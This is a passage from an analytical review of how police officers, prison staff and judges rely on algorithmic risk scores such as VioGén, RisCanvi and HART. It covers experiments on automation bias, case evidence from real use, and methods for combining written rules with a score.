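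These experiments are fairly strong evidence against the idea that people defer to algorithms because they think machines are objective. They provide less evidence about over-reliance, because people who follow wrong advice from an expert and an algorithm equally often would show no automation bias on this test but could still be making far too many mistakes.

### How far people move towards a forecast

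*A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2022; journal version June 2025) used a task much closer to custody work than choosing where to intercept a suspect. Participants read the facts about a released prisoner that RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, uses, and estimated the chance that the person would return to prison for a new crime within two years. Some also saw a forecast from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi and could revise their estimate.

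The study compared lay people with people who had relevant training. The lay participants were recruited online in two rounds, of 247 and 146 people. The trained participants were 25 students or practitioners of data science and 29 people with a background in criminology, social work or the prison system, some of whom used RisCanvi in their jobs. More than half of those 29 were aged 18 to 25, so the group probably contained more students than experienced staff.

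Portela and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen person who returned to prison received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen person who did not. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. All groups became slightly more accurate when they had the forecast, and they moved their estimates towards it. The trained participants were more accurate than the lay participants.

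Movement towards a forecast is easy to measure. If someone first says 30%, sees a forecast of 60% and revises to 45%, they have moved half the distance. But this is over-reliance only if they had good reason to doubt the forecast.

Participants in tasks like this one see the same facts that the tool uses, so they have little reason to think it has missed something. A custody officer who has read a suspect's threats to a former partner has much more reason to think so. Experiments of this kind can show whether people make good use of a generally helpful forecast, but they rarely test whether people still act on a fact that should override it.

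When people have nothing to add to a tool's forecast, they may underuse it more often than they overuse it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's forecasts were more accurate than people who did not, but still considerably less accurate than the algorithm alone. In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their prediction after seeing algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases, but that figure does not show how often they deferred to the algorithm when they disagreed with it. However, Portela and colleagues cite two earlier studies as evidence that lay participants tend to rely on such forecasts too much. The results depend a lot on the experiment's design.

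Portela and colleagues also held focus groups, in which professionals said they did not expect to use a fully automated system but valued algorithmic support for training, consistency and double-checking difficult cases. A forecast can check an officer's judgement only if the officer forms that judgement before seeing the forecast. If the forecast appears at the top of the file, the officer may anchor on it.

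### Whether explanations help

If officers follow bad advice because they do not understand it, an explanation might help them spot the mistake. Selten and colleagues tested this by adding a short reason to half of the conditions, for example that robbery suspects often flee via the motorway. Officers who saw a reason rated their trust about 0.13 points higher on the seven-point scale. The plausible range runs from 0.13 points lower to 0.40 points higher, which rules out a large effect on trust but not a small one. The experiment also found no clear sign that reasons worked differently for obvious and less obvious recommendations. In the thesis, the reasons did not significantly change officers' choices.

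Other kinds of explanation may still help. The sentence in this experiment told Dutch officers something they already knew, that robbers use motorways, and gave them no way to find an error in the system's reasoning. An explanation that a "low" score rests on an empty local file would be more useful, because it would tell the officer where to look. Selten recommends testing explanations that reveal a system's mistakes.

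Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested fuller explanations with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay people. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, chose an area to patrol, saw an AI assistant's choice and then made a final decision. Depending on their group, they saw no explanation, a text explanation, a graphic or both. The explanations covered details such as the assistant's confidence, the factors behind its choice and a similar past case.

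No form of explanation made participants better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. On average, the officers chose the right area in four of the eight rounds and the lay participants in three. The researchers had designed the rounds so that the assistant was right in four and the notes pointed to the right area in five. The lay participants would therefore have done better on average by always accepting the assistant's choice, and better still by always following the notes. They had no easy way to improve because they did not learn their score until the end.

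The officers who saw text and graphics together reported more trust in the assistant, about 61 on a scale from −100 to 100 compared with 41 for the others, but their decisions were no better. This is weak evidence, because there were only 12 officers spread over four versions, and the much larger lay group showed no such rise in trust. Still, it illustrates how an explanation can make people more comfortable with a tool without helping them use it. An earlier experiment by van der Waa and colleagues found that explanations can even lead people to follow wrong advice, which matters for any plan to show officers the rules behind a recommendation.

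In their comments, 12 of the 180 lay participants (7%) said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they went with the assistant because working out whether it was right was too much work. This directly supports the idea that people defer to save effort, but only a small share of the group said it. Half of the retired officers, by contrast, wrote that they reasoned through the case before looking at the recommendation.

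Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) argue in a chapter in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* that appropriate reliance on AI in police work depends on context. A custody suite differs from an online survey in ways that could easily change the results.

### From an online case to a custody suite

Answers in a survey don't decide whether anyone is held in custody. Real consequences might make officers more careful, but they also bring in the fear of blame, which an anonymous survey largely removes. Paying participants for correct answers does not solve this. Portela and colleagues paid lay participants a bonus, but say it was meant to encourage effort, not to simulate high stakes. An experiment that finds little deference under these conditions has therefore tested officers largely without the fear of blame, a likely cause of deference.

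According to the College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*, a planned master's dissertation at Brunel University examines whether people feel less personally responsible when an AI system seems to have settled an uncertain case. Participants with experience in law enforcement or intelligence read about a possible terrorism suspect. The case has five suspicious signs, such as travel patterns, each with a plausible innocent explanation. One group sees no AI output, and four groups see versions of a risk score.

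The project was due to finish in September 2026, and its page on the College's website lists no results. With about 24 people planned for each of the five groups, the study could reliably detect only large effects. A score would have to raise the share choosing a given action from 50% to roughly 86% for a comparison of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The case is also deliberately ambiguous, so the study could show that a score changes decisions but not that it makes them worse.

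Workload is just as hard to reproduce. According to Selten's thesis, high mental load is one of the main causes of automation bias, and a survey experiment cannot recreate it. Mehrotra and colleagues limited each round to three minutes, but lay participants took just over two minutes on average, so most were probably not under much pressure. A custody officer may be booking in several people at once while a solicitor waits and a prisoner needs a doctor.

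Officers may also form habits that these experiments did not capture, because participants saw a tool three or eight times, while an officer might see the same one thousands of times. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, and police had little such experience at the time of the experiment. An officer who checks 200 scores and finds nothing wrong has good reason to check the next one less carefully. Experience can also make people rely on a tool less. Portela and colleagues cite research showing that people may abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than they are.

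How experience changes officers' trust in a score depends on the feedback they get. In a 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid, lay people who were told after every prediction whether they had been right predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial American tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people did considerably worse in later experiments without this feedback. Custody officers get very little feedback, and it comes almost entirely from releases that went wrong. Over time, this could lead them to doubt "low" scores and accept "high" ones.

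Online cases are still useful because random assignment can show that the advice changed the decisions, rather than some difference between officers, which is very hard to establish from custody records. But the experiments cannot show how often officers defer to a score in a real custody suite, and most of what they leave out (tiredness, habit and blame) would probably push officers towards the score. Their failure to find general automation bias is therefore only mildly reassuring.

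### Why selective adherence needs a different remedy

Selten and colleagues see some benefit in selective adherence, because officers who weigh advice against their own knowledge can catch a tool's mistakes. But they also recognise that officers will not correct an error that matches their own prejudice, and that if developers remove a bias from a tool, officers who share that bias will disagree with its fairer recommendations and be less inclined to trust them.

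An invented example shows how large the harm can be. Suppose a tool assesses 500 people from each of two neighbourhoods, A and B. In each neighbourhood it rates 200 people "high", 50 of them wrongly, and 300 "low", also 50 wrongly. Officers detain everyone rated "high" and release everyone rated "low" unless they overrule the tool.

Now suppose that officers think people from B are dangerous and people from A are not, and that this belief adds no information to the score. They overrule a fifth of the "high" ratings in A and a fifth of the "low" ratings in B. Because the belief doesn't help them identify which ratings are wrong, they overrule right and wrong ratings at the same rate.

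| How officers use the score | Wrongly detained in A | Wrongly detained in B | Wrongly released in A | Wrongly released in B | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every rating | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Overrule ratings that clash with their beliefs | 40 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 260 |

The selective officers accept 90% of the tool's ratings, but they make more mistakes than officers who never question it. They also wrongly detain two and a half times as many people from B as from A.

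Training officers to question the tool, the obvious remedy for blanket deference, would make this worse. Suppose a course persuaded the selective officers to question the tool twice as often without changing their beliefs. They would then overrule two-fifths of the ratings that conflict with those beliefs. Total mistakes would rise to 320, and wrongful detentions in B to 150. The same course might help officers who accept every rating, provided it led them to look for contrary evidence.

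Because of selective adherence, supervisors should scrutinize officers' agreement with a score as closely as their disagreement. If officers have to give reasons only for departing from a score, they can accept a prejudiced "high" rating without explanation. Supervisors would also need to break down departures by direction and by group, because the problem is that officers overrule "low" ratings for some people and "high" ratings for others. Even that comparison could mislead if the groups differed in ways the tool did not record. The comparison would be more informative if officers also wrote down their own forecasts before seeing the score, as they did in Durham's trial, because supervisors could then see for which people officers abandoned their forecasts and for which they kept them.

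## What happens when officers use scores in real cases

Records from real cases reflect the effects of workload, habit and fear of blame, which online experiments leave out. Some of the most disputed records come from VioGén, which Spanish police have used since 2007 to estimate the danger to a woman from a partner or former partner. They use the result to decide how closely to protect her rather than whether to hold him in custody, so a wrong "high" rating takes up police time but does not deprive a man of his liberty.

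An officer using VioGén is still in a similar position to a custody officer, with a form, a risk level, and a person whose own account may contradict that level. Martínez Garay (2025) reports in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* that judges can also consider the score when they rule on restraining orders or even detention before trial. Her team found no sign in 2022 that judges generally did so, but warned that VioGén's many false alarms would make the score a poor basis for restricting anyone's rights.

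### From the interview to a level of protection

Police had made more than eight million assessments in almost 900,000 cases by January 2026, according to El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026). *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas* (Baena, 2026) reports 111,166 cases under police monitoring that September. Catalonia and the Basque Country use their own tools.

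The officer who takes the first statement fills in the form. The 2019 version has 35 indicators covering the history of violence, the man, the woman's vulnerability, any children and aggravating circumstances. The officer marks each one "yes", "no" or "not known". The indicators include whether the violence has escalated in the past six months and whether the woman has told the man she wants to leave. Official guidance tells officers to let the woman talk freely and take the answers from her account, then check them against witnesses, relatives and documents.

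VioGén gives each answer a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a risk level of low, medium, high or extreme. The ministry keeps the weights secret. Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which sets out the current procedure, states that the system does not use machine learning and that its cut-offs do not change with use. Each level carries protective measures that police must apply, ranging from mainly follow-up calls for a woman at the low level to round-the-clock police surveillance at the extreme level. Later reassessments are due within 72 hours at the extreme level, seven days at high, 30 days at medium, and 60 or 90 days at low.

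Officers can raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form misses, but only a later assessment can lower it. This makes sense for a tool that protects victims, because someone can die if the level is too low. The same rule would make much less sense in a custody suite, because officers could never correct a false alarm themselves.

Officers' answers also affect the risk level before any override. Two police officers told Martínez Garay's team that almost every indicator requires judgement, such as whether a man's jealousy is excessive or whether he forced his partner to have sex. An officer who doubts the woman may answer "no", which lowers her score, and the file will show no override.

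### Where the 95% figure comes from

The best-known claim about VioGén is that police keep its result 95% of the time. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by a group that campaigns for oversight of algorithms, gives the figure without a date and concludes that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* attributes the figure to officials. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) had already traced it to an unnamed study from 2014. All three reports may therefore repeat one measurement that is now 12 years old and predates two major redesigns of VioGén.

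The 95% figure may also overstate how often officers agreed with VioGén. If officers in 2014 could only raise the risk level, as AlgorithmWatch describes, they raised it in 5% of cases. The other 95% would include cases in which they agreed with the level, cases in which they thought it was too high but could not lower it, and cases already at the top of the scale.

Even officers who could predict new violence perfectly might have kept VioGén's result about 95% of the time. Martínez Garay describes a 2016 study by López-Ossorio and colleagues, some of whom worked on VioGén, that followed 407 women after their first assessment. Within three months, 20 of them had reported new violence by the same man. If officers had known in advance who those 20 were and had raised the level only for them, they would have kept VioGén's result for the other 387, or 95%. Over six months, 49 women reported new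 violence, and the same calculation gives 88%.

The 95% figure alone is not evidence that Spanish officers trusted the tool blindly, but they may still have used it badly by raising the risk level for the wrong women.

The same study shows why being able to lower a level would matter more in custody work. VioGén rated 196 of the 407 women above the lowest level, but only 17 of them reported new violence within three months. Three of the 211 women at the lowest level also did. Most of the tool's errors were therefore false alarms, which officers could not correct.

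### What the killings show

The New York Times found judicial reports from 2010 to 2022 that gave the risk levels of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had put 55 of them, or 56%, at the two lowest levels, negligible and low. The count includes only women who were killed, so 56% is not the system's error rate. Calculating how often a low score is wrong also requires the number of women who had a low score and were not killed.

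The article reports that 83% of active cases at the time were at the two lowest levels, and that the ministry had counted 247 killings among about 814,000 women in the system since 2007. The last column below gives rough estimates, which assume that the percentages in the other two columns apply to those totals.

| VioGén's level | Share of active cases | Share of the 98 killings | Killings per 10,000 women |
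|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible or low | 83% | 56% | about 2 |
| Medium, high or extreme | 17% | 44% | about 8 |

On these numbers, women at the upper levels died at nearly four times the rate of the others, so the score was informative. The real gap may be larger, because police close low-level cases sooner and active cases therefore probably overrepresent the upper levels. In the 2016 sample, just under 10% of women were at medium or above, and using 10% instead of 17% makes the ratio about seven. Protection should also have prevented some killings at the upper levels. However, the 98 cases were not a random sample, and the ministry declined to release the levels for all 247.

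The ministry objects that some of these women died more than a year after their first assessment, and that in other cases a different partner killed them. A more basic difficulty is that killings are rare. Even at the upper risk levels, there was only about one for every 1,300 women.

More recent cases raise the same problem. La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026) reports that a woman killed in Málaga province that January had a low score. Madrid's regional government found that three of the last four women killed in the region since October 2025 also had low scores, and asked for a thorough review of the questionnaire. But if 83% of cases are scored low, a score with no predictive value would put about three of every four victims in that group. A good score could also produce this result by chance quite often, so four cases are too few to show whether the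 score works.

Individual cases are better evidence of over-reliance because they can show what people knew at the time. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. She went to court the next day with a swollen black eye, and the judge refused a restraining order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. The judge had direct evidence of serious violence but gave more weight to the score, although the husband's clean record was a separate reason for the refusal.

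The case of Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her in 2022, involves two failures. Her neighbours said that police never interviewed them, and a police report noted that she was tired and wanted to go home. If the interview was incomplete, poor investigation caused the low score, rather than the reverse. Later, her husband ignored a restraining order, moved to within 500 metres of her and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law says that when he asked her lawyer for help, he was told that the police would do nothing because the score was low. If so, the second failure was that the police relied on an old score after the facts had changed.

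### How the system has changed since 2019

In March 2019 the ministry added a separate homicide scale to the form. The scale drew on research that found only 13 of the 35 indicators had a statistically significant link with killings. VioGén now calculated two results from the same answers, one for any new violence and one for very serious or lethal violence. If the homicide result was high, VioGén marked the case as one of "special relevance" for prosecutors and judges and automatically raised a negligible or low risk level to medium or high.

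Before this change, an officer had to notice signs that a woman with a low score was in lethal danger and then decide to raise the level. Afterward, a fixed rule raised it whenever the form recorded those signs. López Ossorio, the psychologist who helps run VioGén, told AlgorithmWatch that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled after the change. This is enough to make the 2014 acceptance rate a poor guide to current practice. Officers may have had fewer obvious reasons to change the level, or may have come to trust the levels more.

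A new platform, VioGén-2, followed in October 2024, according to Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025), and a new protocol took effect in mid-2025. The protocol keeps the special-relevance alert and abolishes the lowest risk level, called "not detected" in Spanish. The Ministerio del Interior explains that the name didn't fit the outcomes, because some women at that level later suffered serious assaults. The New York Times reports that about 8% of women at that level said they had been harmed again, compared with 14% at the low level. An officer could easily have read "not detected" as "safe", and changing a label is a simple way to prevent that mistake.

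In January 2026 officials told El País that they planned to add indicators for digital violence, attempted strangulation, assaults during pregnancy and threats to kill the woman's children, and to drop indicators that no longer predict anything. They described strangulation as the main sign of lethal danger in cases with physical violence. González Escarraman had reported being choked ten years earlier. Until the form includes strangulation, the risk level will fully reflect it only if an officer recognizes the danger and raises the level.

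In December the new protocol was still in preparation. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the next government will have to introduce it. A team at Miguel Hernández University in Elche is rechecking the indicators and testing whether AI would improve the predictions. The team's director says in El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026) that the ministry's one firm condition is that an algorithm must not decide alone. An officer who approves every result would still satisfy that condition.

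### RisCanvi and the score that stays in the file

RisCanvi is closer to a custody tool, because its results affect when people leave prison. Catalan prisons have used it since 2009. Singh and Castillo explain that it combines 43 facts about a prisoner. Of these, 20 are fixed, such as age at first offence, and 23 can change, such as education. A formula fitted to past cases turns them into a risk level of low, medium or high. Prison teams, which include psychologists, social workers and lawyers, use this level when they advise on parole, prison conditions and rehabilitation. They are supposed to repeat the assessment every six months, but most prisoners wait longer.

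Teams have good reason to question the result. Singh and Castillo also tested RisCanvi on the 1,881 releases from 2019. It missed 84% of those who returned to prison for a new crime and wrongly flagged 5% of those who did not. These rates imply that it flagged about 155 people, of whom roughly 70 never returned, so a "high" was wrong nearly half the time. A "low" is weak reassurance, because about 29% of all those released went back to prison and the tool missed most of them.

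Unlike Spanish police with VioGén, prison teams can lower the level. Singh and Castillo do not report how often teams do this, so there is no figure to compare with the 95% for VioGén. Citing a March 2026 report by the journalist Jiménez Arandia in the newspaper *Público*, they write that in several cases teams had lowered a high score and given their reasons, but prosecutors then cited the original score to oppose parole.

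In such a case, the prison would record a successful override, because staff who knew the prisoner noticed a problem and corrected it. But the first score stayed in the file, and someone who knew the prisoner less well brought it up again at the hearing where it mattered most. Researchers who studied only the prison team would find no over-reliance.

Prosecutors who do this may be deferring to the tool, or they may already oppose release and cite the score only when it is high, which would be selective adherence. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by checking whether prosecutors also drop their opposition when the score is low. Martínez Garay reports that prosecutors tend to give great weight to medium and high levels without considering how unreliable they are, which fits both explanations. In either case, the court needs to see the team's reasons next to the number, and training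 prison staff will not ensure that it does.

### Judges who depart from a score

Neither Spanish system's figures show whether staff depart from the scores in the right cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studies this question for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and they often overrode it in both directions. By law, they could consider only facts relevant to whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime.

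A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people. To separate skill from strictness, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same number

A positive result means that the judge's overrides increased misconduct. On average, overrides raised it by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The 10% who beat the algorithm also reduced the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, whereas the less successful judges widened it.

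The better judges and the less successful ones overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a second model that predicted each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, but the less successful judges did worse than theirs, so whatever they were reacting to beyond those facts was mostly noise.

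One source of noise was recent bad news. After a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the less successful judges became much more likely to detain unrelated, low-risk people. The better judges largely ignored such events. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the less successful judges were also more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little, while the better ones paid attention to aggravating circumstances. They report 62 judges, so the successful 10% is about six people. That is enough to show that judges can depart from the scores skilfully, but it is a weak basis for describing what skilled judges have in common.

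Most of these judges would have done better by following the algorithm more often, which complicates the usual worry about over-reliance. But a judge who overrides at random is about as likely to accept a wrong recommendation as a right one, so she can override the tool too often and still miss its errors.

Research on other courts also finds frequent overrides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their 2026 review that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. That reduction may be more than modest, since it would cut a 50% incarceration rate to about 39%. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the one randomised field trial found no clear effect on errors.

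The review also covers a study by Stevenson and Doleac of a sentencing tool in Virginia. The tool's influence on judges declined over time, which is evidence against the idea that people check a tool less as they get used to it. Judges tended to be more lenient than the tool advised towards some defendants, depending on age, marital status and employment, and harsher towards Black defendants. This could be selective adherence in real cases, although facts missing from the data might explain part of the pattern.

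Judges, however, usually hear arguments from both sides, and they have more independence than custody officers and less to fear from a supervisor. Their willingness to override a score is therefore weak evidence of what a police officer will do on a night shift.

### The missing outcomes of detained people

Nobody sees what detained people would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the selective label problem. An invented example shows how much it can affect a comparison between a person and a tool.

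Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and a tool would also have released 700. They agree on releasing 630 people, 63 of whom go on to miss court or commit an offence. The judge also releases 70 people against the tool's advice, and 21 of them miss court or offend. The misconduct rate among the people she releases is therefore 84 out of 700, or 12%. She detains the other 70 people the tool would have released.

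| Misconduct among the 70 if released | Tool's rate | Judge's rate | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10% | 12% | The tool |
| 21 | 12% | 12% | Neither |
| 35 | 14% | 12% | The judge |

The records are identical in all three rows. The judge may have detained those 70 people because of something the score left out, such as a threat made in court. In that case, assuming that they would have behaved like released people with the same scores would hide the kind of knowledge that makes human review worthwhile.

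Angelova and colleagues get around this by comparing judges. The court assigned cases almost at random, so judges saw similar mixes of defendants, but some released more than others. In the example, suppose judges who release 80% of the people the tool would release see a 9% misconduct rate among those released, and judges who release 90% see 10%. If the trend continues, a judge who released all of them would see 11%. That is the estimate for the tool, slightly better than the 12% for the judge it is being compared with.

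This works only if the trend continues and if judges care only about the risk that the researchers measure. Judges often care about other things too, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted payoff problem. A study that counted only later offences would record some lawful detentions as mistakes, such as those based on doubt about a suspect's name. Assignment is also less random in a police station, because an officer who works Saturday nights meets different suspects from one who works Tuesday mornings. Researchers could compare officers on the same shifts, but they would need a large force and several years of data.

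Police using VioGén can learn whether a woman in the system reports new violence, but the protection they give her affects whether it happens, much as Durham's Checkpoint programme could have affected the outcomes HART forecast. If a woman at the high level isn't attacked, the score may have been wrong, or the patrols may have prevented an attack.

Researchers can test whether a recommendation affects decisions without knowing the missing outcomes. Angelova and colleagues found that release rates fell sharply at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detain. People just above and just below that score have almost the same risk, so the sudden fall shows that the recommendation changes decisions. A police force could run the same check on any score with a fixed cut-off. The check would measure how much the cut-off influences decisions, but not whether that influence is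 good or bad.

Researchers can test over-reliance more directly when a score was miscalculated or based on bad data, because they don't need to know what happened later to tell that it was wrong. Angelova and colleagues describe a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of staff who used a risk score to screen calls to a child-abuse hotline. The system had miscalculated some of the scores, and staff were more likely to override those than the correct ones, so they were catching some of the errors. A custody force could run a similar test by searching its files for scores based on an outdated or incomplete record and checking how often officers had noticed.

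## Ways of joining written rules to a risk score

A written rule can improve on a risk score only if someone knows something the score leaves out and can put it into words. In a police station, that person is often the custody officer, so it helps to know what custody officers notice and how well they can explain it.

### What custody officers notice

Stoneman, Jackson and colleagues (2019) interviewed 16 custody officers in two police forces and analysed 259 custody records from three others for their Loughborough University study, *Investigating the Decision-Making Approach to Risk Assessment in Police Custody*. The study concerns detainees' safety in the cells, not reoffending. An officer booking someone in must judge how likely that person is to come to harm, or to harm others, while in custody. The officer then sets an observation level, from a visit at least every hour to constant watching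 at close range.

The officers described checks that went well beyond the standard questions on the form. They watched people's body language and pupils, and noticed whether they smelled of drink. They looked up warning markers in national and local records, often before meeting the person, and asked the arresting officers what friends or relatives had said. One worried most about people who had never been in custody and might not press the button for help. Another pointed out that a simple drink-driving arrest can cost someone their licence and then their job. Many raised alcohol withdrawal because, as one put it, "an alcoholic will die if they don't get treated".

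A force could turn some of this into rules quite easily, such as "if the person drinks heavily every day, call a healthcare professional before setting the observation level". Other parts would be harder, because officers often mentioned gut instinct or a feeling about someone that they couldn't explain.

Stoneman and colleagues also tested how well three statistical methods could predict the observation level that officers chose. They started with 23 facts from each record, such as age, reported drug use and demeanour. One method was a decision tree. The other two, discriminant analysis and logistic regression, give each fact a weight and add up the weights. The table gives the share of records at each level that each method predicted correctly.

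| Visits the officer ordered | Discriminant analysis | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 60 minutes | 31.4% | 25.0% | 68.6% |
| Every 30 minutes | 86.2% | 88.7% | 72.8% |
| Every 15 minutes or more often | 72.1% | 74.6% | 77.0% |
| All records | 72.0% | 73.1% | 73.0% |

These figures imply that about half of the people were on 30-minute visits, so predicting that level for everyone would have been right about half the time. The models were clearly more accurate than that, but the two that add up weights predicted more frequent visits for most of the people whom officers had put on hourly visits.

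The models predict the level an officer set, not whether anyone came to harm, so they don't show whether officers chose well, and they would repeat any mistake that officers routinely make. They also suggest that officers' accounts of their reasoning are incomplete. The day of the week helped predict the level in two of the three models, but officers hardly mentioned it, except to say that weekends could be busier.

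Stoneman and colleagues conclude that a purely statistical tool would miss much of what officers use, but that officers' judgement needs more structure. They call for research on combining statistics with expert insight through structured professional judgement, in which a trained person works through set factors and then makes a judgement that no formula fixes. Stoneman's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing risk assessment in police custody using a mixed methods approach* (2021), explores a "fast and frugal tree" for this purpose, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions, any of which can settle the answer.

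The thesis also found that officers' decisions depended on how busy the suite was, how many staff were on duty and how much risk the officer was willing to accept. Someone who wrote rules by copying what officers do would copy those influences too.

### Turning know-how into rules

Knowledge that experts cannot explain may still be possible to write down. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a 1987 study by Biederman and Shiffrar of people who sort day-old chicks by sex for a living. They had learned by sorting live birds while experts checked the results, and none remembered seeing simple diagrams. The researchers taught beginners one visual cue in about a minute, and the beginners' accuracy on 18 hard photographs rose from 60.5% to 84%.

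Rules about people in custody are much harder to check than the cue for sexing chicks, because anyone can eventually find out whether a chick was male. The same paper quotes Camerer and Johnson's warning that experts whose feedback is slow, infrequent or unclear will not learn that their rules are wrong, and custody officers mostly get feedback of this kind. A force should therefore test a proposed rule on past cases, even if an experienced officer suggested it, although the records will show outcomes only for people whom officers released.

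Written rules can also contain vague words, a problem lawyers call open texture. If a rule begins "if the person has made a credible threat", someone must still decide what is credible. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) tested a method in which legal experts draw a statute as a tree of "and" and "or" conditions, and a language model judges only the vague ones. The test applied the German offence of incitement to hatred to online posts. Of the posts the combined system marked as illegal, 80% to 86% were illegal, compared with 34% to 49% when language models worked without the tree. The combined system still found 82% to 89% of the illegal posts.

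In a custody suite, the officer would probably answer the vague questions. The tree would make sure nobody skipped a condition, but it could not correct an officer who wrongly dismissed a threat.

### Rules that a computer finds in data

A computer can also produce if-then rules by searching past cases. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, built a program that finds the best short list of such rules. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

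share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

λ is the penalty for each added rule. With λ at 0.005, an extra rule must cut the error rate by more than half a percentage point to be worth adding.

Angelino and colleagues ran the program on records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would face a new charge within two years. The most typical list predicts a new charge for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no new charge for everyone else. Such lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS.

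An officer can read this list in seconds, which nobody could do with HART's 509 trees. But it is still a learned score, and it contains nothing about threats, injuries or the law. It predicts a new charge for every 19-year-old man in custody, even those with no record.

The details of the rules also depend on the sample. When Angelino and colleagues repeated the search on ten overlapping sets of records, about three of the ten lists had an extra rule that predicted a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. Some lists would predict a new charge for a 24-year-old with three prior offences, and others would not. Angelino and colleagues warn that such lists only predict and cannot be used to make policy, partly because they don't account for causes or for some errors doing more harm than others.

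An expert can sometimes spot a condition missing from a learned rule. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) describes an example from breast-cancer screening, in which a search of the data found a statistically significant rule linking the density and volume of calcium deposits to cancer. The radiologist had no such rule and considered it risky to use without further evidence. The radiologist's own version also required the deposits to have an irregular shape. A learned rule can become a written rule in the sense used here only after someone who knows the field has checked it and can explain why it should hold and when it should not.

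Once a force has rules it trusts, it can join them to a learned score in several ways. In the formulas below, levels run from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

### Rules that bar the score

The simplest kind of rule switches the score off:

output = no score, if a barring rule applies

output = score level, otherwise

One such rule might be "if national databases hold records about this person that the score did not use, do not show the score". It would have applied to the former soldier whose record HART could not access. Another rule, based on the law, could hide any forecast of reoffending while the officer decides whether there is enough evidence to charge.

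A bar can also apply to out-of-date scores. The College of Policing's *Detention and custody risk assessment* requires custody officers to review their own assessment when a detainee is charged, refused bail or released. A similar rule could withdraw any score computed before the latest of these events.

The screen would have to explain why there is no score. Otherwise an officer might take an empty box to mean "low", the same risk as with VioGén's old "not detected" level. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) make a similar point about software in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to join language models to rules. They want every system to distinguish between a failed computation, an unclear answer and an unknown fact.

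### Minimum and maximum levels

A rule can instead set a minimum level, so that the higher of the two results counts:

final level = max(score level, rule level)

Suppose a rule sets the level to at least "high" (3) for anyone who has threatened to kill a named person in the past week. If such a person scores 1, the final level is max(1, 3) = 3. VioGén's homicide scale has set a minimum of this kind since 2019.

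A maximum works the other way:

final level = min(score level, rule level)

If a rule allows at most "moderate" (2) for people whose offences are all more than ten years old, a score of 3 is lowered to 2. Agencies can also use a table to set the result for each combination of score and rule, as American courts do with the decision matrix that turns Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores into release conditions.

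When several checks all set minimums, adding another cannot weaken the existing ones. Handschuh and colleagues call this a "fail-safe union" and cite a hackathon entry that screened 500 invented invoices, including 300 that should not have been paid. A language model alone paid 178 of the 300 and coded checks alone paid 89, but the two together paid none.

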